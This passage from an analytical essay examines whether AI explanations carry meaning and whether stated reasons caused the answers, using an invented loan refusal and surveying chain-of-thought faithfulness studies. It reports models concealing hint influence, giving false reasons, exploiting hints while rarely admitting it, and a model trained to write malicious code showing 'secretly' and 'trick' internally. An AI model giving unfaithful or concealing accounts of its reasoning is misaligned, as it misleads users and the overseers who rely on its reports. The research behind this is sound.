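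This shows that a small part of the internal activity controls the answer, but the answer may not be a report in the ordinary sense. The model might not have picked a sport before it had to name one, so the swap could have changed its choice. Another experiment better separates reporting a thought from choosing an answer. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activity, and they injected the direction for "lightning" while it processed the user's message. The model named lightning only when it reached the point of reporting the thought. Across many concepts, it named the injected one in most trials, so the injected state shaped the report. However, when the researchers injected nothing and began the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought, its most likely next word was "elephant", which shows that a model can also report a thought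 that nobody implanted.

Some information affects the output without being available in this form. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" was not among the active directions. It appeared there when they asked for the part of speech. A question can therefore create the state that the model then reports. Similarly, Lucie's request for a reason might lead a model to state a factor it had used, or to produce a plausible one it hadn't. An accurate report of what is active after her question may not describe what produced the refusal.

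Access to internal states is neither necessary nor sufficient for intention. People often misjudge why they acted, but they still mean something by what they say. A thermometer's reading depends on the temperature, but the thermometer intends nothing by it. Similarly, a system could report its internal states with perfect accuracy without aiming to influence what its reader believes.

Gurnee and colleagues' method could still help test for such an aim. In a model trained to write malicious code, they found the words "secretly" and "trick" active internally. Deception is an aim about someone's beliefs, so this is closer to a communicative intention than finding an antonym is. But the words could also be active because the model recognized a deceptive situation. Researchers could alter the model's representation of what the reader already knows and see whether its explanation changes to supply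 what the reader now seems to lack. If it did so consistently across wordings and repeated samples, the second premise would be hard to defend.

### Whether a chain of thought is addressed to anyone

In all these cases, somebody asked the model a question, but a chain of thought may have no audience. Levy and colleagues argue that it is stored computational state, meaning information that the process leaves for its later steps. They compare the model to a person working on a problem at a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and they can add one word between resets. The person would write whatever helped them continue, perhaps in abbreviations that a visitor would misread.

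One mathematical example is a program that computes the sixth Catalan number (part of a sequence used in counting problems) from the earlier ones. It writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and 42. Each number helps to produce the next, but the list doesn't contain the rule. Another program could add 10 to every number it stores and subtract 10 when it reads them back. It would still correctly report 42, but its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and 52, and a reader who took those for the Catalan numbers would be wrong about all of them.

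The example proves that such a code is possible, not that language models use one. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that training on ordinary language may favour reasoning that follows the usual meanings of words. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes a weaker problem. In one solution to a geometry problem, two steps that checked for errors looked equally important. One had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its final answer, while the other, which found a sign error, raised it from about 52% to 94%. The second step's wording described something useful, but a reader couldn't have told from it how much the step mattered.

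A chain of thought that stores information for later steps could still be communication, as a note to oneself is. But someone who writes a shopping list expects to read and understand it later. When developers reward only correct final answers, training doesn't require the chain of thought to inform anyone, and a later step can use a token without recognising an intention behind it. If developers also reward chains that people find clear, readers' responses affect what the model writes.

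There is a better case for calling a post-hoc explanation communication, because it answers a particular person's question and developers have trained the model on people's ratings of such answers. The text therefore has a function related to its readers, though that function may not be to inform them. The training does not depend on Grice's further condition, that readers believe the explanation partly because they recognise an intention.

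A bank's model might generate "history 14 months, postcode band C, decline" before refusing Lucie credit, and "because your credit history is short" when she asks why. The note about her postcode could have contributed to the refusal, but the model did not generate it to tell her anything. Its later explanation answers her question but came too late to affect the decision.

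## What gives an explanation its meaning if no one intends it

If the sceptics are right that Lucie's letter is meaningless, then it is neither false nor an unfaithful explanation. That is hard to accept. As Stone and Stojnić point out, people who criticise a chatbot for saying false things assume that its sentences mean something.

To keep that assumption, we have to reject one of the sceptics' two premises. Cappelen and Dever reject the second in a later book, arguing that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent on a par with humans. Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever never explain in the book what a communicative intention would be in a system that works as ChatGPT does. Stone and Stojnić instead reject the first premise, that meaning requires such intentions.

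### Meaning without an intention

Dr X wants to remind his child about a school test, but sends "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a nurse by mistake. The nurse tests a patient at four. Stone and Stojnić think the nurse can fairly say she followed the doctor's instructions, and that it would be bizarre to tell her the message had no meaning. A defender of the intention requirement could reply that Dr X did intend to communicate, but with someone else.

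Slips of the tongue are harder to explain away. A quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but accidentally says "rats" instead of "cats". She loses the point because what she said was false, even if everyone can tell it was a slip. Her sentence was about rats, though she never intended to use that word.

The intention requirement may still be true of a language as a whole. Perhaps "rats" means rats only because generations of speakers used it to talk about them. But if their intentions are enough, Lucie's letter can mean something even if no one intended that particular letter. We then need to explain how past use of a language gives meaning to a sentence that a machine generated.

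### Words that keep their ordinary meaning

On Stone and Stojnić's account, two people use the same word if the items they select from their mental vocabularies trace back to the same coining. By this test, "racket" is two words. The one for sports equipment goes back through French and Latin to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, and the one for noise began in Middle English as an imitation of a sound. A wave that happens to trace "Spain" in the sand has not produced a word, because it selected nothing from a mental vocabulary.

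Language models select words in this sense. During training, a model learns to represent "racket" one way near "tennis" and "serve" and another way near "din" and "banging." When the model later generates the word, one of these learned patterns is active, and its causes can be traced through the training text to human speakers. The conventions of English then give the word its meaning. Taking part in those conventions would require intentions, but the model's output only has to accord with them, just as a chess program can make real chess moves without intending to follow the rules.

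"I declined the loan because the history is short" therefore has its ordinary English meaning, and it is false if the length of the history made no difference. Stone and Stojnić draw the same conclusion about ChatGPT's promise to judge Amanda Guinzburg's essays by reading them. They also imagine her conversation with a supernaturally fast but otherwise human demon, and with simple software that stitches together retrieved passages. The sentences would mean the same in each case, but their truth could differ, since the demon might have read the essays. This helps researchers test explanations, because they can hold a sentence's meaning fixed and ask which processes would make it true.

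The main difficulty is that conventions may not fully determine what the sentence means. By convention, "I" refers to whoever is speaking. If one program scored Lucie's application and a language model wrote the letter, "I declined the loan" is true of the bank but false of the language model. "Short" also needs a standard of comparison, and English has no rule for how many months of credit history are enough.

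Stone and Stojnić reply that conventions determine more of what a speaker's words mean than most philosophers think. Their example is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People find this odd and take the speaker to have called Reagan "her", although Thatcher would make better sense. The sentence still sounds odd even if the speaker explains that she meant Thatcher. Stone and Stojnić conclude that a rule about parallel clauses, not the speaker's intention, connects the pronoun to Reagan.

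The example is good evidence that intentions don't always determine what a pronoun refers to, but weaker evidence that conventions always do. Stone and Stojnić have made similar proposals for vague words such as "short", but they accept that the wider programme needs more work. In Lucie's case, the bank can easily fill the gap by writing "we" and stating the number of months.

### Inherited names and functions

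*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* argues that a system could fail every test for having thoughts and still use words meaningfully. It separates theories of how mental states get their content from theories of how words get theirs. A word's meaning depends on a language that already exists, so a newcomer can rely on what others have established. The paper applies two theories of word meaning, from the philosophers Gareth Evans and Ruth Millikan.

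Evans described the use of a name as a practice with producers and consumers. Producers know the person named and keep adding information about her. Consumers pick up the name from others and can refer to her even if they have never met her. According to the paper, a language model can use names meaningfully but can't be a producer. If the letter mentioned "Lucie", the name would refer to her because it came from people who know her.

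This helps less with the rest of the sentence, since Evans's account concerns names and the letter's accuracy depends on "because" and "short". Consumers of a name also depend on producers for information about its bearer, and no producer can tell the model why it refused Lucie. The letter could therefore be about Lucie even if it contained no information about the decision.

Millikan's theory covers more of the sentence because it treats pieces of language somewhat like biologists treat organs. The heart's function is to pump blood, since pumping explains why animals with hearts survived and had offspring. A diseased heart still has that function, although it performs it badly. Similarly, people keep making statements because statements lead hearers to true beliefs often enough to be useful. The word "because" presumably survives because it often directs people to the reason for something.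 On this account, a model that generates "because the history is short" reproduces a form of words that already has a function. If the history made no difference, the sentence is false and fails to perform that function.

However, developers later adjusted the network, partly according to which answers people preferred. If that explains why the model now generates "because", the word's function may be to satisfy readers, and a false explanation that satisfied them would fulfil that function. A defender of Millikan's theory can reply that people liked these explanations since they took "because" to introduce a reason, so the new function depends on the old one. That is plausible for a letter in ordinary English, but less so for text that a system generates for its own later use, which may have been through many rounds of training without any reader relying on it.

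### Content from training and use

Cappelen and Dever look for the content of a system's outputs mainly in how people built and use the system. In their original story, Lucie gives the bank access to her financial history and social media accounts, and a program called SmartCredit assigns her a credit score of 550, which is too low for a mortgage. She asks what 550 means and what makes it mean that.

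The bank shows her a diagram of a network with ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections. She points to a unit in the middle, whose output begins with 13,483, and asks what this number indicates about her creditworthiness. The bank first replies that it means nothing by itself.

Cappelen and Dever defend externalism, the view that what a word or state means depends partly on things outside the speaker's head, or outside the machine. They therefore think the bank is looking in the wrong place. Nobody could discover why a banknote is valuable by studying its molecules, because its value depends on how people use it. They start from Saul Kripke's account of names. Parents name a baby, other people pick up the name from them, and each new speaker intends to use it for the same person. Someone at the end of this chain can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman without knowing anything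 that distinguishes him from other physicists.

SmartCredit was not present at any naming and does not intend to use words as others do. Cappelen and Dever therefore turn to a more abstract version of Kripke's account, arguing that training on old cases that people had labelled "high risk" or "low risk" anchors SmartCredit's output to the property of being high risk.

What a system's output means can then differ from the words on the screen. SkinVision, a program that evaluates moles, might print "Malignancy chance = 73%". Suppose a programmer had made it print a murder verdict instead in the same circumstances. In the book, even Alfred, an imaginary sceptic, agrees that its training would still have made it a medical program.

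On this view, "the history is short" in the sentence about the loan means whatever property the system's training tied those words to. If developers trained it on cases where the words went with short histories, the words have their ordinary meaning. If they trained it only to produce letters that applicants accepted without complaint, their meaning is less clear. Lucie would need to know how the developers trained the system before she could say whether her letter was true.

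Even full training records may not settle what a system's output means, because more than one property can fit them. Cappelen and Dever imagine that Pat, a programmer, wrongly labels three people as high risk. SmartCredit might then be anchored to being high risk, or to being either high risk or one of those three people. Appealing to what Pat intended would rule out the second property but bring a human intention back into the theory.

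The choice of scoring rule creates a similar problem. If an applicant is high risk but the program gives this a very low probability, two common rules penalise the mistake differently.

| Probability the program gave to "high risk" | Brier score (sum of squared errors) | Log-loss score (minus the base-10 logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.9602 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 1.9960 | 3 |

The more extreme mistake raises the Brier penalty by less than 2% but the log-loss penalty by 50%. If the program makes its worst mistakes about bitcoin speculators, the choice of scoring rule could determine whether the property that best fits its training is "high risk" or "either high risk or a bitcoin speculator".

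Cappelen and Dever choose between such candidate meanings by asking which would give the system's users the most knowledge. The answer depends partly on how many speculators apply and what the bank does with them, so two banks could run identical copies of SmartCredit and get outputs that mean different things. This may be acceptable for a score that only bank staff see, but it is a serious drawback for a letter, because Lucie would have to know about the bank's other customers to understand a sentence in her own language.

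### Leaving the meaning to interpreters

A more radical proposal is that interpreters create all the meaning. In Cappelen and Dever's dialogue, Alfred at first says that SkinVision's output means nothing, and that it is the doctor reading it who says the mole is probably malignant. Stone and Stojnić see a similar tendency in researchers who describe the meaning of chatbot text as an illusion created by the reader. They warn that this view, taken far enough, makes all meaning depend on the interpreter, including the meaning of what people say.

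In the simplest version, the sentence about the loan means whatever its reader takes it to mean. If Lucie concludes that nothing else stood in her way, and a loan officer thinks the sentence gives one factor among several, it means something different for each of them and neither can have misunderstood it. Even an applicant who misread "history" as "income" would be right, and a bank that surveyed its customers would never find a misreading.

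To define misunderstanding, we need a meaning that can differ from both what the speaker had in mind and what the hearer understood. Another of Stone and Stojnić's examples shows why. Dr X wants a nurse to give Mary her medication at six. He looks at his watch, points to what he thinks is her room and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But his watch stopped an hour ago, at four, and Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, so the nurse gives the medication to Jane at seven. The nurse did what Dr X said, which wasn't what he meant. If the words had only the meaning each person gave them, nobody could say whose mistake it was.

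A less extreme version relies on an ideal interpreter. The philosopher Donald Davidson suggested that we interpret speakers using a scheme that makes most of what they believe true. Real readers can then be wrong if they depart from the best scheme. But this is a poor standard for judging explanations. Suppose a model writes "because the history is short" in 100 refusals, and the postcode alone made the difference in 95 of them. An interpreter trying to make as many explanations true as possible would translate "the history is short" as "the postcode is a bad one". The 95 false explanations would become true, so the more consistently a model gave the same false reason, the more faithful it would appear.

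Timothy Williamson tried to avoid bad translations by having interpreters maximise knowledge instead of true belief. In one example, Alex believes he can judge character from faces. He looks at Bea and attributes three traits to her, all wrongly. By chance, Ceres, who lives in New Zealand, has exactly those traits. If we wanted to make most of Alex's beliefs true, we would say that Alex's "she" refers to Ceres. But he knows nothing about Ceres, whereas he can see that Bea is in front of him, so maximising his knowledge correctly implies that "she" refers to Bea.

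Cappelen and Dever adopt this principle but count the interpreter's knowledge instead of the speaker's. This change doesn't clearly solve the problem of the 100 refusals. An auditor who has discovered the pattern learns most by reading "history" as "postcode", but Lucie hasn't discovered it and will form a false belief unless the words have their ordinary meaning or someone tells her about the code. We therefore have to choose whose knowledge counts, and for a letter to Lucie it should surely be hers.

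She reads the letter according to the conventions of English, so Stone and Stojnić's theory describes this case best. For a unit in the middle of a network, training and use are better guides to what the output means, because a number such as 13,483 has no ordinary meaning there.

### From content to reasons

Cappelen and Dever use externalism to criticise a common approach to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable. Their argument has four steps:

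1. There are no reasons without content. Unless SmartCredit has said something, for example that Lucie is high risk, there is nothing to justify, and a reason has to have content itself.
2. We must know exactly what a system said before we can ask for its reason for saying it.
3. We can't find this content by examining the system's internal computation, because it depends on external factors.
4. Studying the network will therefore not give us reasons.

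They support the conclusion by pointing out that people have long explained and justified their actions without knowing how their brains compute anything. They admit that none of this gives Lucie a justification for her score. They offer the argument as a first step that shows how a system could say something that needs justifying.

The first two steps are reasonable, although Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that some philosophers think certain reasons are facts rather than things with content. The fourth doesn't follow from the third. A chemist can't find a coin's value by analyzing its metal, but an engineer who wants to know why a ticket machine rejected the coin has to examine its weight and the machine's sensor. Similarly, external factors could determine what "high risk" means while the internal computation explains why the program applied it to Lucie.

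The comparison with people has the same weakness. We can give reasons without knowing any neuroscience, but that doesn't rule out neuroscience showing that a reason is wrong. Cappelen and Dever describe knowledge of the internal structure as unnecessary and say it is tempting to go further and call it irrelevant. Their conclusion that this approach is "bound to fail" requires that such knowledge be irrelevant, and they give no separate argument for that.

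### Three kinds of reason

Philosophers use "reason" to mean at least three things, and Cappelen and Dever leave open which one explainable AI should provide. A normative reason counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. Reducing child obesity is a normative reason for a government to tax sugary drinks, even if legislators introduce the tax because they own shares in bottled water companies.

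A motivating reason is the consideration for which someone acts, and an explanatory reason is a fact that explains why they acted. The two are often hard to separate. In an example that Cappelen and Dever take from the philosopher Maria Alvarez, John punches Peter because Peter has betrayed him. The betrayal motivates John, but it explains the punch only because he knows about it. The table applies the distinction to an invented version of Lucie's refusal in which only her postcode made a difference.

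| Kind of reason | John punches Peter | The system refuses Lucie |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | Perhaps none, since betrayal may not justify a punch | People with short credit histories default more often, if that is true |
| Motivating | Peter betrayed John | Lucie lives in a certain area, if the system can act for reasons at all |
| Explanatory | John knows that Peter betrayed him | The system registered her postcode and would have approved her with a different one |

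"Because your credit history is short" could be an attempt to give any of these kinds of reason. It may be a good normative reason, since the bank can cite default rates to defend refusing people with short histories, but it is false as an explanatory reason in this version of the case.

An important objection to Cappelen and Dever's argument is that a claim about what caused an answer can be checked only against the causes of the answer. The bank has to change Lucie's history or postcode and see whether the answer changes, or trace how the system used them. Neither a theory of content nor a list of good grounds for refusing a loan can replace that work.

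The objection concerns explanatory reasons, while Cappelen and Dever seem to mean normative reasons when they say that Lucie should receive a "justifying reason". If so, both sides can be right. The bank could justify a refusal without studying the network, but the justification wouldn't show that its letter correctly described the decision. A justification alone therefore can't meet the European requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied".

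To show that a system's motivating reason for refusing Lucie was her short history, researchers would need an account of content to establish that some state of the system represented the length of her history, and a causal test to establish that this state made the difference. Gurnee and colleagues' experiment with "soccer" and "rugby" did both on a small scale. Although the network alone didn't supply the labels for its internal directions, studying it revealed something about why the model gave its answer.

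Cappelen and Dever are right that a causal check doesn't always require looking inside the network. The bank learned a lot about its system by changing one entry at a time in 100 applications. But if two processes inside a system lead to the same refusal, such tests may not show which one was at work in Lucie's case.

### Concepts that no human has

So far we have assumed that whatever drives a decision could be put into English. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, consider the possibility that it couldn't. They imagine a community where people have begun to die younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic records, and identifies a crucial factor. The system points to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor might be a disease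 that nobody has named. It might also cut across categories such as disease and violence, so people would struggle even to work out what kind of thing it was.

According to Cappelen and Dever, when a system generates "Lucie is high risk", its output may not mean what that sentence means in English. The system could be using our words to express a concept of its own. Cappelen and Dever don't claim that any existing system has such concepts.

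Suppose the bank's system refuses everyone in a category G, which no English description captures. Of 100 applicants in G, 80 have short credit histories, so the system writes "because your credit history is short" in every letter. The other 20 don't even have short histories. The 80 who do may wait several years, still be in G and be refused again. If the system's words express G, reading the letter as ordinary English gets its meaning wrong.

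No exact translation is possible if English has nothing with the same content. Cappelen and Dever suggest two other ways of relating such content to ours. The first, which they call bridging, looks for something in our language that corresponds to the system's concept well enough to be useful. It might be similar, as "short credit history" is to G, or it might capture only part of the content, as a description of a painting leaves out some of what the painting shows.

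When neither works, we can look for something that plays a similar role. "Ouch!" expresses pain and "I am in pain" reports it. Their meanings differ, but a listener who treats one as the other will usually understand well enough. To do this for an AI system, we would have to ask what its content is for and find something of ours that serves the same purpose. Lucie might not need a name for G if the bank could list the changes that would move her out of it.

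The second way is integration, in which people acquire the concept themselves. They could coin a word, "gloobish", and define it as having whatever feature the system picks out when its red light flashes. Cappelen and Dever call this semantic deference, because the reference to the system is part of what the word means. Defining a word this way is easy but nearly useless. If the bank wrote to Lucie that it had refused her because she was gloobish, the letter would be true, but she would learn only that she had the feature the system had picked out.

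People want metasemantic deference, in which they rely on the system to give the word its meaning, but the word then means the feature itself. People often defer this way to experts, whose knowledge fixes what technical words refer to. It isn't clear that they can do so with a machine, since deference may require them to think that the machine knows something. We would also need to know what gives the system's own states their content. If causal contact does, people might pick up the concept by working with the system for long enough. If content depends on conventions of trust and truthfulness, they may not be able to, because the system may be unable to take part in such conventions.

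Not everything can count as alien content. In one of Cappelen and Dever's examples, Alex claims that his pet rock is saying that it is snowing, because rocks mean things by having quartz crystals in certain places. To rule this out, Cappelen and Dever ask whether the supposed content could play any of the roles that content plays for us, such as guiding action. The rock's supposed content plays none of them, whereas G would at least explain whom the bank refuses.

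Stone and Stojnić's theory gives a different account of the letter about G. Because the letter's words trace back to ordinary English words, it is an ordinary English sentence that gives the wrong reason. Any alien concept is in the network, not the letter. On this account the letter is false and needs correcting, whereas a mistranslated letter would need a better interpreter. This account makes more sense for Lucie, because she can read the letter only as English and only the bank can change it.

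Either way, someone would have to establish that G is a real category, because a badly trained system could also refuse people in a pattern that fits no English description. Cappelen and Dever mention that people might learn an alien category from examples, which suggests a test. If bank staff who had studied past refusals could predict new ones better than the existing descriptions allowed, they would have learned something the descriptions miss, even if nobody could yet say what it was.

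## Tests of whether stated reasons caused the answer

Once we know what an explanation claims, we can test whether the claim is true. The bank tested its letter by changing one entry at a time in 100 applications. Researchers test language models in a similar way. They add something to the prompt that influences the answer and check whether the explanation mentions it, or they alter the reasoning text and see whether the answer changes.

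### Planting a cause

In a hint test, researchers choose the cue that influences the model, so they know what its explanation should mention.

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. They ask it again with a cue that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C.
3. They keep only the cases where the answer switched to the cued option.
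4. They calculate the share of those cases in which the explanation acknowledges the cue.

Suppose researchers ask a model 200 questions, first without a cue and then with one. With the cue added, the model keeps its original answer to 130 questions, switches to the cued option on 60, and switches to another option on 10. Only the 60 switches to the cued option count toward the acknowledgment rate, so if 24 of those 60 explanations acknowledge the cue, the rate is 24 ÷ 60 = 40%.

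Some of the 60 answers may have switched by chance, because a model can answer the same question differently when asked again. Suppose the researchers repeat the 200 questions without the cue, and 6 answers move to the option the cue would have favoured. About 6 of the 60 switches then probably had nothing to do with the cue, and the model had no reason to mention it. If all 24 acknowledgements came from the other 54 cases, the acknowledgement rate for those cases is 44%. The test also leaves out every question where the model chose the cued option from the start, although the cue may have influenced some of those answers.

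Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) traces the method to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In that paper, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert or a pattern in the position of the correct options. These features changed the models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the models rarely mentioned them in their reasoning.

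Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used six kinds of hint to apply the test to reasoning models, which are trained to generate a long chain of thought before answering. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. When reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs) led models to exploit hints more often, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

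A low rate shows that the explanations omitted something, but not that the reasons they gave were invented. A model that receives the professor's opinion may generate more arguments for C, including one that looks sound, and then answer C partly because of that argument. Its explanation then leaves out the professor's opinion but reports an argument that contributed to the answer. To detect invented reasons, researchers have to test the stated reasons directly.

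### Deciding what counts as an acknowledgement

For *Lie to Me*, Young tested 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 300 questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Every hint added to the prompt for a given question pointed to the same randomly chosen wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a hint switched a model's answer to that wrong answer.

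In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young compared ways of judging those 10,276 explanations. In one, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. In the other, software first searched the text for 38 patterns, such as a reference to what the professor believed, and counted any match as an acknowledgement of the hint. A panel of three language models then judged the texts without a match by majority vote.

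| Hint | What it tells the model | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet | Acknowledged, according to the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags on the question list this as the correct answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
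| Unethical information | This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Young concluded from Sonnet's judgements that models acknowledge hints involving rule-breaking more readily than hints involving social pressure. The pipeline's judgements don't support this, because by its count models acknowledged the professor's opinion, a form of social pressure, more often than any other hint.

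For the professor's opinion, the pipeline counted 883 acknowledgements that Sonnet rejected, while Sonnet counted only 2 that the pipeline rejected. The two methods agreed on 56.5% of these 2,034 cases, which is hardly better than chance. The pipeline accepted 97% of the texts and Sonnet 54%, so if they had picked texts at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on 53.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses the improvement over chance as a share of the improvement possible:

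κ = (56.5 − 53.7) ÷ (100 − 53.7) = 0.06.

The pipeline's search and Sonnet's question disagree because a model can mention a hint without admitting that it relied on it. A model might write "The professor thinks it's C, but I'll check for myself" and then reach C by an argument that would be unconvincing without the hint. The search counts this as an acknowledgement, although the sentence suggests that the professor's view did not decide the answer. Sonnet's question is the better test of whether the stated reason was the real one.

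A mention of an influence can still help someone looking for signs of trouble. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued in 2025 that reasoning text can be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness". A supervisor who reads that a professor recommended C knows what to investigate, even if the model presents its answer as independent. But Lucie wants the reason for her refusal, and a passing reference to her postcode followed by an argument about her credit history would leave her with the wrong one.

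The choice of judge also changes the ranking of the models.

| Model, in the pipeline's order | Acknowledged, according to the pipeline | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet | Place in Sonnet's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% | 1 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0% | 75.3% | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% | 2 |
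| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% | 73.1% | 6 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 80.2% | 56.9% | 10 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1% | 62.8% | 8 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 71.9% | 81.0% | 3 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4% | 60.9% | 9 |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% | 11 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% | 12 |

The pipeline ranks Qwen3.5-27B first and OLMo-3.1-32B ninth, while Sonnet ranks them seventh and third. *Lie to Me* describes the relative rankings as stable, but the companion paper's analysis contradicts this. Neither paper checked the judges against human labels, so the data don't show which ranking is better. Both judges do rank Seed-1.6-Flash last and score the newer DeepSeek and Qwen models higher than their predecessors, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B.

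DeepSeek-R1 has published rates of 39%, 74.8% and 94.8%. The last two differ only because different judges were used. Chen and colleagues also used a version of Claude Sonnet as their judge, but Young worded the hints more explicitly and may have tested a later version of the model, so the 39% isn't comparable with either of the other figures. A developer could raise its model's score considerably by choosing a more explicit hint and a more lenient judge.

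All of these hints also point to wrong answers, which may make them easier to notice. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles with hints. It acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If other models behave similarly, hint tests overstate how often models acknowledge cues that lead them to the right answer, which are presumably more common.

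### What reaches the final answer

Users of a chatbot often see only its final answer or a summary of its reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the reasoning text and the answer separately for hint-related keywords, using 10,506 cases in which one of the same 12 models had followed the hint.

| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
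| In the reasoning only | 55.4% |
| In the answer only | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

The models differed greatly in how often the keywords appeared in their reasoning but not in their answers. This happened in 94.7% of cases for Step-3.5-Flash and 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. A keyword appeared in 93% of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning texts but in none of its 819 answers. The rate also varied by type of hint. Models that mentioned the professor in their reasoning left him out of the answer in 38.7% of cases, compared with 72.2% for the supposed earlier answer.

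The data don't establish Young's suggestion that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. The prompt asked for exactly one option, so a model could reasonably answer with little more than a letter, leaving out every reason along with the hint. The keywords also included ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation". These are likely to appear somewhere in several thousand tokens of reasoning, whether or not the text discusses the hint, and much less likely to appear in a short answer.

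To test for suppression, researchers would need answers that give reasons, and would need to check whether those reasons leave out the hint. Whether or not the model is suppressing the hint, someone who sees only the answer will usually not learn about it, even when the model has generated several sentences about it.

### Editing the reasoning

Researchers can also change the reasoning text itself instead of adding a cause to the prompt. Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced four such tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) and ran most of them on a single large model from Anthropic. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 reasoning texts for each question. The texts averaged four sentences, which is short by today's standards.

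In the truncation test, researchers cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence in turn and made the model answer from what was left. If the answer is the same at every point, the model could have reached it without the rest of the text. In the second test, they had another model rewrite one sentence of the reasoning to include a mistake, then let the original model continue from that sentence.

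In one question, 30% of "Huhulians" own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The correct answer, 7.2%, was slightly nearer to 6% than 4.67% was, so the model was evidently working from the altered text.

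Lanham and colleagues cut off the model's stated reasoning or inserted a mistake at different points, then plotted how often the answer matched the original at each point. Their score is the area above this curve, so a score of 0 means that the intervention never changed the answer. The table gives scores for four of the eight question sets.

| Questions | Truncation score | Mistake score | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
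|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic problems (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning had a large effect on the algebra answers and almost none on the easy science answers. On the logic problems, the reasoning often changed the answer, but the model was right about as often as before.

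The other two tests checked whether the reasoning text helped the model in ways unrelated to its stated content. In one, Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to see whether the model benefited only from having more tokens over which to compute, and accuracy didn't rise. In the other, they paraphrased the reasoning to see whether the model encoded information in its choice of words. Performance stayed similar, so the wording didn't seem to contain hidden information.

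An unchanged answer is harder to interpret than a changed one. If the model notices the inserted mistake and corrects it, the answer stays the same, and the test counts the model as having ignored the text. Truncation has a similar weakness, because a model that can work out 17 times 24 without writing anything down may still write an accurate account of how it did so. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning produced after the answer is fixed can be faithful. They aimed to rule out particular failures and did not regard any single test as proof of faithfulness.

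Later researchers have sometimes relied more heavily on these tests. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) gave four commercial models 100 school-level maths problems. Each reasoning text scored 1 if the model's answer changed when it had to respond without reasoning, and 0 if it stayed the same. With a single reasoning text per problem, the averages were 0.54 for GPT-5.2, 0.44 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.26 for Gemini 3 Flash. A model that can solve such problems without reasoning first will score low even if its explanations are honest.

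Mehta also reports that Claude's score rose from 0.27 to 0.89 when it generated five reasoning texts per problem and the test used the most common answer. A measurement error seems more likely than a real change in the reasoning, because the answers in five independently sampled texts should, on average, differ from the model's answer without reasoning about as often as the answer in a single text does. For instance, software extracted the final number from each text, and if it extracted the wrong one, the test would record a changed answer and score the reasoning as faithful.

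### Supplying a reason and asking for it back

Hint tests don't show whether the reasons in an explanation were invented, and editing a model's reasoning doesn't show how the model would later explain its answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined the two methods in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They wrote a reason into the model's reasoning text, checked whether it changed the answer, and then asked the model to explain the result.

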